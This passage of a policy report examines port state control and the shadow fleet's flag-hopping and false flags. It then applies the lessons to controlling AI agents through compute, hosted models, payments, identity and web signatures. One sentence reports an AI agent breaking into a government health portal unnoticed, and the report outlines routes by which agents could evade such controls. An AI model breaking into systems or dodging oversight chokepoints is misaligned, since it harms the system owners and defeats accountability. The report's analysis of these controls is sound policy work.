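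Because ports can exclude ships, port access works like membership of a club, which can reserve its benefits for those who follow its rules. Most benefits of safe shipping, such as clean beaches, go even to people who contribute nothing. DeSombre applied the idea to other clubs, including trade unions that boycott ships with badly treated crews and fishing agreements that shut out the catch of ships that break the rules.

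The port states' methods fit this account well. Ships flying a White List flag can face fewer inspections in Europe, and a register can advertise that advantage. Some states with open registers have even joined the port states that inspect their ships. Panama, the Marshall Islands and Vanuatu are full members of the Tokyo MOU, although the Marshall Islands carried out only 12 inspections in 2025.

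Exclusion does not explain why new registers with poor records keep appearing. If exclusion were costly enough for every owner, such flags would have no customers. Evidently some owners do not need the best ports, or own ships so old that risking a ban makes more sense than paying for repairs. DeSombre's account best fits owners who want to trade everywhere for many years.

Labour conditions are the other difficulty. Port inspectors had few rules on pay and employment contracts to enforce until the Maritime Labour Convention came into force in August 2013. They now use it regularly. In 2025 Bulgaria, Romania and Russia detained 218 ships in their Black Sea ports, and labour defects contributed to 53 of those detentions, according to the Black Sea MoU.

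Inspectors mostly find the labour problems they can see. Of the 9,108 defects in working and living conditions that the Tokyo MOU recorded in 2025, 5,133 concerned health protection, medical care and social security, and 1,920 concerned accommodation, recreation and food. Only 348 concerned conditions of employment, which covers contracts and wages. Perhaps few crews have such problems. Inspectors may also miss them, because a false payslip is much harder to spot than a filthy galley during a few hours on board, and sailors who need their next contract may not complain.

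Even full compliance with the convention would leave wages very unequal, because its minimum wage is only a guideline and owners under open flags can still hire crews from poorer countries. Cheaper labour was the main reason American owners moved to Panama. The large open registers could therefore accept stricter rules on fire pumps and hulls and keep the advantage that mattered most to their customers. They might have resisted much harder if port states had demanded European wages.

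## How ships escape port control

Some owners avoid inspection instead of repairing their ships. They change a ship's flag or the society that certifies it, keep it away from strict ports, or give it false papers. The shadow fleet is the hardest test for port control. It is a large group of mostly old tankers that carry sanctioned oil for owners who hide their identity, and its operators use all of these methods.

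### Changing flag or classification society

An owner can improve a ship's risk profile with paperwork alone. Moving the 18-year-old bulk carrier in the Rotterdam example from Togo's flag to a White List flag would reduce its score from four points to three. Until July 2027, the move would also protect it from a first ban for repeated detentions.

A good register may refuse an old ship. Panama has announced that it will stop registering tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old, according to *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI. A very new register may be easier to join. Its flag will probably have had too few inspections for the Paris MoU to rank, so a ship gets no risk points for flying it, however careless the register is. The ship's own detentions still count, because inspectors record them under its permanent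 IMO number.

Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, tested whether owners respond to inspections in this way. They used inspection data on 7,500 ships over six years and bivariate probit models, which estimate two yes-or-no outcomes together. In general form:

The ship changes flag if xβ₁ + u₁ > 0

The ship changes society if xβ₂ + u₂ > 0

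As in Knapp's model of accidents, x stands for the ship's characteristics and β for their weights, while u₁ and u₂ stand for unobserved factors. The model allows u₁ and u₂ to be correlated, because a single unobserved factor, such as an owner's plan to sell the ship, could lead to both changes.

Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and society. So were ships that had changed them before.

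This pattern is consistent with owners avoiding inspectors, but it does not establish their motive. Owners may also be more likely to sell ships in bad condition, and a buyer may prefer a register it already uses. In other cases, the register may have expelled the ship or the classification society may have withdrawn its certificate, leaving the owner no choice but to change. The link with earlier changes is just as ambiguous, since it could come from owners who repeatedly avoid inspections or from ships that owners often resell.

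A change in the rules would make a better test. Some large registers may lose their top grade under the new flag lists of July 2027, although their ships are no worse than before. If the riskiest ships then leave for flags that still earn a good score, they will probably be doing so to avoid inspection.

### Trading where inspection is weak

The owner of a banned bulk carrier can look for cargo outside the Paris MoU region, preferably in countries that rarely detain ships, such as Viet Nam. This trade probably earns less, but the owner may still prefer it to paying for new steel.

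A tanker can also pass close to Europe without entering a port. Much of the shadow fleet's traffic sails from Russia's Baltic oil ports, Primorsk and Ust-Luga, through the Danish straits, according to EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers*. The Paris MoU has suspended Russia, so the loading port is outside the system. Denmark cannot inspect a passing tanker as freely as one in harbour, because foreign ships have a right of passage. Some tankers also transfer their oil to another ship at sea, so they need to enter even fewer ports.

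The oil still has to come ashore somewhere, and the main buyers, China and India, have port inspectors. Chinese inspectors are among the strictest in Asia. But the inspectors' job in both countries is to check the ship's safety and working conditions, and neither country has to enforce European or American sanctions. A government that wants the oil may also be reluctant to delay the tanker carrying it.

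In May 2026 the Paris MoU acknowledged that port inspection has "inherent limitations" against ships that deliberately avoid its ports. It called for more international cooperation and information exchange, which would help its members identify these ships but would not bring them into port.

### False flags and forged papers

A ship flies a false flag if it claims to be registered in a state that never registered it. Ships broadcast a nine-digit radio number whose first three digits denote the flag state, according to Infomarine's *Flag states rush to flush out fake registries*. An operator can change this number and buy a matching certificate from a fake register with a convincing website.

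Some of these registers claim to act for countries that do not register ships. Malawi is landlocked and has no body that registers ships, but 24 sanctioned ships claimed its flag while carrying Russian oil in 2025, according to Global Trade Review's *Russian vessels using false flags to transport billions worth of sanctioned oil*. In July 2025, a Malawian official asked the IMO to act against the fraudsters.

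The Democratic Republic of the Congo first raised the problem at the IMO in 2017, when it reported about 73 ships using its flag fraudulently (IMO, *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships*). By November 2026 the IMO had identified 587 falsely flagged ships, up from 529 in April (Schuler 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). Some of the long-term increase may come from better reporting, since nearly 40 member states have now complained that others are misusing their flags. Of the 529 ships, 356 had no classification society, according to Marine Insight's *IMO Identifies 529 False-Flagged Ships*, so probably nobody independent regularly checks their hulls and engines.

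A port inspector can ask the supposed flag state whether it registered the ship, so a false flag is a poor way to get through a European port. It is much more useful to a ship that stays at sea or calls at ports that don't check.

False identities undermine the inspection system more directly. Lloyd's List's *The good, the bad and the ugly* reports that a North Korean scheme tricked the IMO into issuing numbers for ships that did not exist. A real ship could then use one of these numbers to show a record with no detentions or sanctions. An inspector on board might notice that the ship did not match its supposed size or builder, but a database search would show nothing wrong.

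Fraudsters forge insurance too. RUSI describes Ro Marine, a sham insurer in Norway that claimed to cover oil tankers but had neither financial backing nor regulatory approval. Even a genuine policy is void if the ship flies a false flag, according to *Flags of inconvenience* (2025), a report by the energy research centre CREA.

### How large the shadow fleet is

In early December 2026 the EU had 677 of the fleet's ships on its sanctions list and Britain had 655, according to EU Insider. The two lists overlap, so the numbers cannot be added. These counts are the firmest available minimum, because each government has named the ships, but experts believe hundreds more are operating.

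Counts are higher under broader definitions. Insurance Journal's *Dark Fleet Seeking Russian Protection as US Seizes Oil Tankers* (2026) counts almost 1,500 tankers carrying Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil. The maritime data company Windward counted more than 2,100 vessels in sanctioned trades of all kinds in the first quarter of 2026, according to Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration*.

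France's defence minister said in December that the shadow fleet carries about 80 per cent of Russia's oil exports. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026) reports that sanctioned shadow tankers, a narrower group, carried 67 per cent of Russia's seaborne crude in September.

New registers have helped the fleet grow. When Liberia removed tankers belonging to Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, Gabon's register, run by a private company in the United Arab Emirates, quickly took them. According to Global Trade Review, 134 ships changed flag within three months of being sanctioned by the EU, the United States or Britain. Six registers that had no Russian oil ships before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine each had at least ten by September 2025.

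A coastal state can end up paying when one of these ships has an accident. The tanker *Caroline Bezengi*, built in 2001, ran aground in a marine reserve off Oman with 800,000 barrels of Russian crude on board. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) puts the clean-up cost at $200 million to $500 million. The company registered as the owner had already dissolved, the flag state had suspended its register because of fraud, and no insurer had come forward. When the *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off France in 1978, France at least knew which state was responsible for supervising the ship.

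### Flag states that are unwilling to control their ships

Critics of open registers mostly no longer doubt that small states such as the Marshall Islands can control ships owned elsewhere. A small state can hire reputable classification societies, keep a few offices in major ports and remove bad ships from its register.

Some newer registers seem unwilling to control their ships. The shipping press calls them "flags of deceit", meaning states that knowingly help the shadow fleet to operate. Their registrations are real, unlike those claimed under a false flag, so other states normally have to respect them.

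Some lawyers argue that other states may nevertheless refuse to recognise the flag state's exclusive authority. They reason as follows:

1. A flag state has exclusive jurisdiction on the high seas so that somebody keeps order on every ship.
2. Its authority therefore depends on a duty to control the ship.
3. A state that knowingly shelters dangerous or fraudulently run ships has refused that duty.
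4. It can then no longer use its authority to keep other states from acting.

On this view, the registration remains valid and the ship is not stateless. The flag state only loses its right to exclude others.

The main obstacle to non-recognition is the *Saiga* judgment, in which the Tribunal refused to let Guinea disregard a ship's flag for lack of a genuine link between the ship and the flag state. The Tribunal also noted that a state with evidence of poor control can report it to the flag state, which must then investigate. Supporters of non-recognition answer that the judgment protects the validity of registrations, and that the duty to investigate has little effect if a flag state ignores every report.

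They also cite Britain's decision in 1826 to authorise the seizure of armed Greek merchant ships because Greece's government could not control them. This supports the idea that a flag's authority depends on control, but it fits the new distinction badly, since Britain described the Greek government as willing but unable to control the ships.

The argument is plausible, but states would be unwise to rely on it without strong evidence. A government may not know what its private registrar is doing, and it may earn very little from the arrangement. The Cook Islands, which registered about 50 ageing tankers in the Russian trade in 2024, expected only NZ$66,000 a year from its register. Such a government might remove the ships in response to diplomatic complaints. Russia could also use the argument against Western flags. It has already detained the Greek-owned tanker *Green Admire* as it was leaving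 an Estonian port, which RUSI describes as retaliation.

### Boarding stateless ships

No flag state can object on behalf of a ship with a false flag, because no state has given it nationality. Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a ship on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is stateless.

On 1 December 2026, an EU naval force used this power against the tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea. According to EUNAVFOR's *Flag Verification Boarding Conducted by Operation Atalanta Forces*, Spanish forces boarded with the captain's cooperation, photographed the ship's documents and confirmed after further checks that it had no flag. The ship had 24 crew and no cargo.

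The EU force then let the tanker continue its voyage. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains that the right to check a ship's nationality does not automatically include a right to seize the ship for breaking sanctions. Some lawyers think any state may apply its own law to a stateless ship, while others require a further connection, such as harm to that state. On either view, the boarding state also needs a law of its own that covers the conduct. The same limits would affect proposals to treat unregistered AI agents like stateless ships.

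States have more power in their own waters. Estonia detained the tanker *Kiwala* in April 2025 after finding that Djibouti, whose flag it flew, had not registered it. European countries seized more than a dozen suspected shadow tankers in the first 11 months of 2026, according to MarineLink's *Western Allies Consider More Ship Boardings to Disrupt Russian Shadow Fleet* (2026).

The seizures changed how the fleet operates. In mid-June the British navy seized the *Smyrtos* in the English Channel on suspicion that its Cameroonian flag was false. Over the next two months, Windward found no falsely flagged tankers loading Russian oil, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026). The IMO's worldwide count of false flags still rose during the year, but it covers ships in every trade.

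Many operators switched to the Russian flag:

- Between January 2025 and June 2026, 107 tankers joined Russia's register. Of these, 93 were already under sanctions, and more than half had flown a false flag after governments sanctioned them (The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched* (2026)).
- From July to early October 2026, another 86 ships linked to the fleet joined (FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026)).
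- By September, Russian-flagged ships carried 36 per cent of the oil that the shadow fleet delivered, more than ships under any other flag.

RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* noted a slowdown after January and suggested that Russia might not want to take in the whole fleet. The figures since July make that look less likely.

The move helps coastal states in one way, because they now know which government is legally responsible for the ship. But that government depends on the oil revenue, and a foreign warship would generally need its consent to board the ship on the high seas. Russian warships have begun to escort some tankers, and in May 2025 Russia sent a fighter jet when Estonia's navy tried to divert a suspected shadow tanker. Boardings have therefore worked fairly well against false flags but much less well against the oil trade.

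On 4 December 2026, France, Britain and a group of partners promised more coordinated boardings and inspections. The agreement gives them no new legal power, and the United States was not on the published list of supporters, according to gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026). European navies are also short of ships and personnel.

### Pressure on registers

Port states cannot forbid a country from registering a ship, but governments can make it harder for a register to do business. Panama has removed more than 650 ships from its register since 2019 after diplomatic pressure, according to RUSI. Comoros and Gambia were registering many shadow tankers in early 2025, then cut back after European sanctions on the company that managed their registrations.

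In *Russia tanker operators step in as others in non-G7 fleet retreat*, Lin (2026) reports that tankers run by Chinese companies loaded 20.2 million barrels of Russian crude in June 2026, down from 24.7 million in January, as some registers became stricter. Russian operators increased their shipments over the same months. The pressure from registers probably made the trade more awkward and more dependent on Russia's own companies, without stopping it.

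Registers also find it hard to act together. Thirteen of them share information about ships they have refused or removed, but a ship that one of them expels can join a register outside the group within days. In April 2026, the IMO approved its first guidelines on registering ships, which cover checks on owners and protection against fraud but are not binding. To create a stronger incentive, RUSI proposes that the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that assesses countries' controls on money laundering, also assess ship registers. A bad assessment can damage a country's reputation with banks, which would probably worry a small state more than losing some registration fees.

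### Insurance, certificates and port fees

Tankers need insurance against oil spills, which gives governments another way to put pressure on their owners. By July 2025, Britain had questioned 343 ships about their insurance as they passed through the English Channel, though answering is voluntary. RUSI finds that the questioning works on ships that depend on European ports, but port inspectors can already reach those ships. Others can avoid the British checks by sailing around the Channel, as the sanctioned tanker *Blue* apparently did in August 2025, when it appeared off Ireland under a false flag of Benin.

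Most of Russia's crude exports no longer depend on Western insurers and shipowners, so those firms could not stop most of the trade by refusing to serve it. In January 2026 only 23 per cent of the exports travelled on tankers with Western insurance or with a flag, owner or operator from the G7 countries and their allies, according to S&P Global. The European Commission has proposed banning ships insured in Russia. All 27 member states must agree, and some oppose parts of the package that includes the ban.

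The Paris MoU is writing guidance on how inspectors should handle ships suspected of having fraudulent registrations or certificates. This should make it harder for a ship caught at one European port to find a more lenient one. The guidance is sensible, but it does little about ships that no longer call at these ports.

The United States is considering action against whole registers. In May 2025 the Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates ocean shipping in American trade, opened an inquiry into foreign registration practices, including fraudulent certificates and frequent changes of flag. The inquiry only gathers evidence, but Tono's *Flags of Convenience Part Two* explains that a 1920 law allows the commission to charge ships up to $1 million a voyage, limit their visits to American ports or ban certain cargoes.

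These powers could pressure Panama or Liberia, whose ships need American ports, to check owners more carefully. They would not affect a tanker that sails only between Russia and India. A fee on every ship under one flag would also penalize owners who maintain their ships well, and it could push the worst ships into registers with no American trade to lose.

Tono wants ports to look up each ship's ultimate owner in a global register linked to IMO numbers. One example is the *Kydon*, a Bahamian-flagged ferry. Customs officers in Puerto Rico seized 573 pounds of cocaine on board in 2020, but nobody publicly pursued the ship or its owner. A ferry's owner may not know what is in a customer's container, which weakens the example. The proposal makes more sense for the *Caroline Bezengi*, where a verified record of the people behind the dissolved company would have given Oman somebody to pursue.

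### When port control loses its hold

Port control works only if a ship's owner wants something from a participating port. If the ship can earn enough without those ports, the owner loses nothing from a ban.

Ships can escape port control if a rival market is large enough to support them. Russia has oil to sell and other countries want to buy it, so hundreds of tankers can work outside the system. The owner of an old cargo ship has no comparable customer and may have to accept poor freight rates in a weakly inspected region. Port controls can therefore exclude a few bad ships much more easily than a trade that two or more large countries want to continue.

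Evasion also depends on how much a new identity costs. A shipowner saves money through fraud if a false certificate is cheaper than a repair and nobody checks it before the ship loads. Seizures made false identities riskier for tankers in European waters, until a state with a navy offered them a genuine flag.

Finally, the threat of lost income deters only an owner who expects to stay in business. A company that owns one old tanker can collect payment for its voyages, then dissolve after an accident. Inspectors can detain such a ship if it enters port, but they cannot count on its owner to repair it beforehand.

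## Which services an AI agent needs and who can refuse them

Like a port, a service provider has power over an agent's deployer only if the agent needs the service and cannot easily get it somewhere else.

Suppose a deployer in a haven runs an agent that buys concert tickets in France and resells them to fans at a profit. EU consumer law forbids traders from reselling tickets if they used software to get around limits on how many each person could buy. The agent runs on a rented server and uses a hosted model, one that runs on another company's machines, to choose its next step. It pays by card, holds accounts with ticket sellers and uses their websites. A provider could refuse it at each of these five access points.

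| Access point | What the agent needs | Who controls it | What the provider can see | What refusal stops | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Machines to run its software | Cloud and data-centre companies | Billing details and the amount of computing used | Everything the agent runs there | Another host, or the deployer's own machines |
| Hosted model | Decisions about what to do next | The model's developer, or a company that hosts it | The text and images the agent sends, and the replies | The agent's work, until it switches models | Another host, or a downloaded model |
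| Payments | A way to pay and be paid | Banks, card networks and payment companies | Payer, seller, amount and time | Card purchases and bank transfers | Cryptocurrency, or an ordinary card that a person lends it |
| Accounts and identity | An account in somebody's name | Online platforms, email and phone companies, banks | Activity in the account, sometimes the holder's legal name | Use of that service | Another account, perhaps in a false name |
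| Websites | Pages and forms that respond to it | Site owners and companies that filter their traffic | The agent's requests and where they seem to come from | Whatever the agent wanted to do on that site | A rival site, or traffic that looks human |

Each provider sees only part of what the ticket agent does. The cloud company knows how much computing the agent uses but little about what it buys, while the ticket seller sees the purchases but may not realise that an agent is making them.

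### Customer checks by cloud companies

A cloud company can cut off a customer almost immediately. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that these companies can already monitor and limit how much computing each customer uses, because they have to bill for it. A chip seller has much less control once it has shipped the chips.

But a cloud company can tell little from a bill about what the machines are doing. The ticket agent's server might cost no more than one that hosts a small shop's website, so the company would have no reason to look at it. Proposals for regulation have therefore focused on who the customer is. In know-your-customer checks, which banks already carry out, a company verifies a customer's identity before providing a service.

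In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers under a written programme and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). The companies would also have to report customers who train large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The department could then forbid American cloud companies to deal with a particular foreign customer or an entire foreign jurisdiction. The power over whole jurisdictions goes further than port state control, since inspectors may not detain a ship for its flag alone.

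Slack, Duffy and colleagues warn in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the checks could be burdensome. They also call the proposal's definition of a cloud service expansive, since it would include services that only relay internet traffic or look up web addresses. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

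A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register imposes a narrower duty. When certain advanced chips are sold to China, the final recipient must screen its own customers to prevent prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

Identity checks would give French authorities someone to pursue after a complaint about the ticket agent, provided the checks identified the people who own the shell company that rented the server. The checks would not reveal that the agent was breaking the rules.

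### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. BIS concluded that its rules did not cover providing computing power over the internet, and repeated that view in 2014.

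Foreign subsidiaries were another possible way round the controls. Since November 2023 the rules have required a licence to export the chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. BIS repeated this on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

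A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it should prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. Its main provisions, as set out in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), are these:

- **Who needs a licence:** Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, knowing that they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
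- **What counts as significant:** More than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), either in one data centre or across several that work as one.
- **Changes of use:** The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers later, even if somebody else originally imported the chips.
- **Existing customers:** Data centres that already serve these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

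TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says that buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence rules.

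The rental trade is good evidence that computing havens can work. For about four years, Chinese companies could rent machines abroad that they could not freely import. Most of this was apparently legal, although Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule contains contestable claims about some of the earlier arrangements. Renting is even easier than changing a ship's flag, because the customer only has to send data to another country.

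Chinese companies' renting of advanced chips abroad suggests that the chips are a real chokepoint, since the companies would have had less reason to rent if they could have got equally good chips at home. American export law also applies to the chips abroad, even when a manufacturer builds them into a foreign-made server, so the US Bureau of Industry and Security can set conditions for a data centre in Malaysia. But the chokepoint is of limited use if the controls cover only delivery of the machine, and the US government took four years to extend them to renting.

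The rule is a poor model for port inspection in one respect, because it depends on where the customer comes from, regardless of how the customer behaves. It resembles the EU's closure of its ports to Russian-flagged ships more than the detention of a ship with a broken fire pump.

It would also miss the ticket agent, because BIS set the threshold with large AI developers in mind and a single agent needs far fewer than 760 advanced chips. A regulator could lower the threshold, but it would then have to deal with a huge number of ordinary customers.

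### Hosted models and downloaded models

The company that hosts an agent's model can see far more than the company that rents out the agent's server. Perplexity, an American AI company, offers a web browser, Comet, with an agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Without those replies, the Assistant could not continue the search. A US appeals court observed that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", in a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

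A host could therefore refuse to serve an agent because of what it does. If the ticket agent's requests included both a limit of four tickets per buyer and a plan to open 50 accounts, the host would have better evidence than any other provider.

The host might not notice an agent's misconduct. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to notice its own agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. Closer monitoring would invade people's privacy, because an agent's screenshots can include its user's messages, bank balance or medical appointments.

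A deployer can avoid the host altogether by downloading a model. What the deployer downloads are the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. If each weight takes up half a byte, a common compressed size, the memory needed is easy to work out:

- 30 billion weights × 0.5 bytes = 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good graphics card for gaming.
- 1 trillion weights × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes, which fits on a server with eight H100 chips.

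Even the larger machine has only about 1 per cent of the computing power needed to trigger the November rule. Regulators trying to track hardware at the smaller end would have to follow millions of gaming graphics cards.

Once a deployer has a model's weights, the developer cannot see how the deployer uses them or take them back. Thousands of hobbyists already run open-source agents on their own machines, according to an August 2026 essay by Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson, discussed by the economist James Broughel. Few of them are likely to be hiding from anybody, but a deployer who wants to hide can use the same software. Private hardware therefore makes refusing access to computing power or hosted models a less effective way to control agents.

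The remaining three services are harder to replace at home. An agent on a private computer still cannot buy a ticket unless a ticket seller accepts its request and payment.

### Payments by registered agents

If an agent simply types its user's card number into a shop's payment page, the bank may be unable to tell the agent from the user. It may not know who made the agent, or whether the user agreed to the purchase. In 2025 Mastercard and Visa announced schemes to deal with this, called Agent Pay and Intelligent Commerce. In outline, they work like this:

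1. The card network checks the company behind an agent and registers the agent.
2. A user links a card to the agent, confirms their identity with the bank that issued the card, and consents to the agent's use of it. The user can set limits, such as a maximum price.
3. The network issues a token, a substitute card number tied to that agent and that user's permission.
4. The agent pays with the token. Before the payment goes through, the network and the bank can check that the right agent is using it within the user's limits.

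The bank can cancel an agent's payment token without replacing the card. The card network could refuse all of a misbehaving agent's tokens at once, at every shop that takes the card. This is the closest commercial equivalent to a ban from all of a region's ports.

But the scheme mainly protects the cardholder. The ticket agent's deployer consents to every purchase, so the payments would pass all these checks even if the agent broke the ticket seller's limit. A card network would learn of the violation only from the seller or a regulator.

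An agent that stays outside the scheme can also try to pay with an ordinary card number. Card networks can keep such agents out only if shops can recognise them and are willing to lose the sale. *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'* (Gorelov) argues that banks urgently need new rules for verifying agents as well as customers.

Cryptocurrency can replace ordinary payment services only where the seller accepts it. An agent may be able to pay some of its running costs in cryptocurrency, but it would have more trouble buying tickets from a French concert hall.

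Broughel suggests that payment and computing companies collect a small fee on each transaction an agent makes. A similar fee on email would deter spam, which exists because sending an email costs nothing. At a penny a message, ten million messages would cost a spammer $100,000, while most people would hardly notice the charge. Nobody could collect such a fee on email, but agents' transactions already pass through companies that bill their customers.

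A fee could work well against fake reviews or mass messages, because each one earns very little. It would hardly deter the ticket agent's deployer, who would pay a penny to make €50. It also wouldn't have prevented the Medicare breach, in which the agent bought nothing.

### Accounts and legal identity

Many online services know their customers only by an email address and a username. One person exploited this by generating music automatically and streaming it from fake accounts, earning more than $10 million in royalties from Spotify. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites this case in arguing for "identity binding", which links an agent to a person or company that the law can hold responsible.

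Identity binding means verifying a person's or company's identity, then linking it to an agent or to a particular action. The website that deals with the agent doesn't have to receive the name. A trusted intermediary could keep it and disclose it only when necessary, much as internet providers give customer information to criminal investigators.

This would help most with agents whose deployers are careless or mildly dishonest. If the ticket agent's accounts could all be traced to one company, the seller could enforce its per-buyer limit. A determined fraudster could still use a false identity or a shell company. Broughel accepts this but notes that banks have the same problem, and nobody treats it as a reason to abolish customer checks.

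Chan and colleagues worry more about harm to honest people. Anyone who collects identities can lose them in a data breach, and people who fear exposure may not report wrongdoing or express unusual ideas. They conclude that identity binding may be inappropriate for some uses of agents. A bank has good reason to know who is behind an agent that moves money, but a news site has much less reason to know who is behind an agent that reads its public pages.

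### How a website can recognise an agent

A website can refuse an agent only if it can tell that an agent is visiting. Many agents identify themselves with a short piece of text called a user-agent string, but any other program can copy it. Sites can also check the IP address a request comes from, but this is unreliable too, because many different customers use addresses that belong to the same cloud company.

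Web Bot Auth is a proposed way for agents to sign their requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is a draft describing it for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A private cryptographic key produces the signatures, and anyone with the matching public key can check them but cannot forge them.

1. The agent's operator creates the two keys. It keeps the private key secret and normally publishes the public key at a known web address.
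2. When the agent wants a page, its software signs the website's name or the page's full address. The signature also covers the time of signing, an expiry time and an identifier for the key.
3. The agent sends the signature with its request. It should also say where to find the public key.
4. The website, or a company that filters traffic for it, gets the public key and checks the signature.
5. The website then decides whether to answer. If a request has no signature, the site can refuse it and ask for one.

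An eavesdropper might copy a signed request and send it again, so the draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Agents should also include a random number that they use only once, so that a website that records these numbers can reject a repeated request.

Under the draft, a signature shows which key signed the request but does not "express authorization, delegation, or consent". A ticket seller could confirm that a request came from a particular company's agent without learning whether a customer had asked for it or what the agent would do next. The keys must not be tied to a particular human, so the seller would have to identify the customer another way.

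A signature is more like a number on a ship's hull than an inspection. It is a much weaker identifier than an IMO number, because an operator can make a new key in seconds. Its value to a website therefore depends on whether good behaviour earns a key a reputation that the operator wants to keep.

Signing is voluntary. Meunier and Major write that the protocol is the wrong choice for an agent that does not wish to identify itself. A site could require all agents to sign, but then dishonest ones would try to pass as people.

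### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerns what a website can do about an agent it does not want. Amazon sued because Perplexity's Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts, at their request, to find and buy products. Amazon alleged that the Assistant did so without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms of service.

On 9 March 2026 a federal court in California ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out while the case went on. The court thought Amazon would probably win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, because Amazon had not authorised the access, even though the customers had.

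The appeals court for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August. The reasoning, as explained in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), was roughly this:

1. The law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer, which means entering the computer system itself.
2. "Whoever" refers to a person, so the software cannot be the one that enters.
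3. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. They sent instructions to the user's computer, which then contacted Amazon.
4. The user therefore accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity did not.

The court held only that Amazon would probably fail under this law and a similar Californian one. It did not require Amazon to accept shopping agents, and it left open claims for breach of contract. It also said that the result could be different for an agent that has more autonomy or contacts a website more directly.

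Amazon tried again to stop the Assistant, but the appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 21 September that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling relied heavily on how those servers communicate, so a factual mistake could matter a great deal.

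Amazon had meanwhile blocked Muse, an agent from Meta, from its store. American websites can evidently still refuse agents by technical means, but they have less legal protection if an agent gets through, especially on pages that anyone can read. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the same appeals court held in an earlier case, *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, that copying publicly available data is not access "without authorization".

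These cases give Perplexity a reason not to sign its agent's requests, since a reliable signature would make it easier for Amazon to refuse the Assistant. Signing with Web Bot Auth is more attractive to operators whose agents are welcome on websites, such as agents that bring customers to a small shop.

The ticket agent would be in a weaker legal position than the Assistant because it runs on a server the deployer rents and contacts the ticket seller directly, with no user's computer in between. An American ticket seller could plausibly argue that the deployer had accessed the seller's system. But the seller would have to find the deployer to sue, and then enforce any judgment in the haven. Blocking the agent is quicker, if the seller can recognise it.

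### Operation Choke Point and Broughel's reply

Cowen and Pearson want untethered agents to register and hold capital, which they could lose if they caused harm. Nobody can enforce that on an agent that has no accountable owner, so they would make the companies it deals with liable instead. A computing or payment company would then risk liability by serving an unregistered agent. Cowen and Pearson borrow the economist Shruti Rajagopalan's comparison of such an agent to a stateless vessel that "every compliant provider may refuse".

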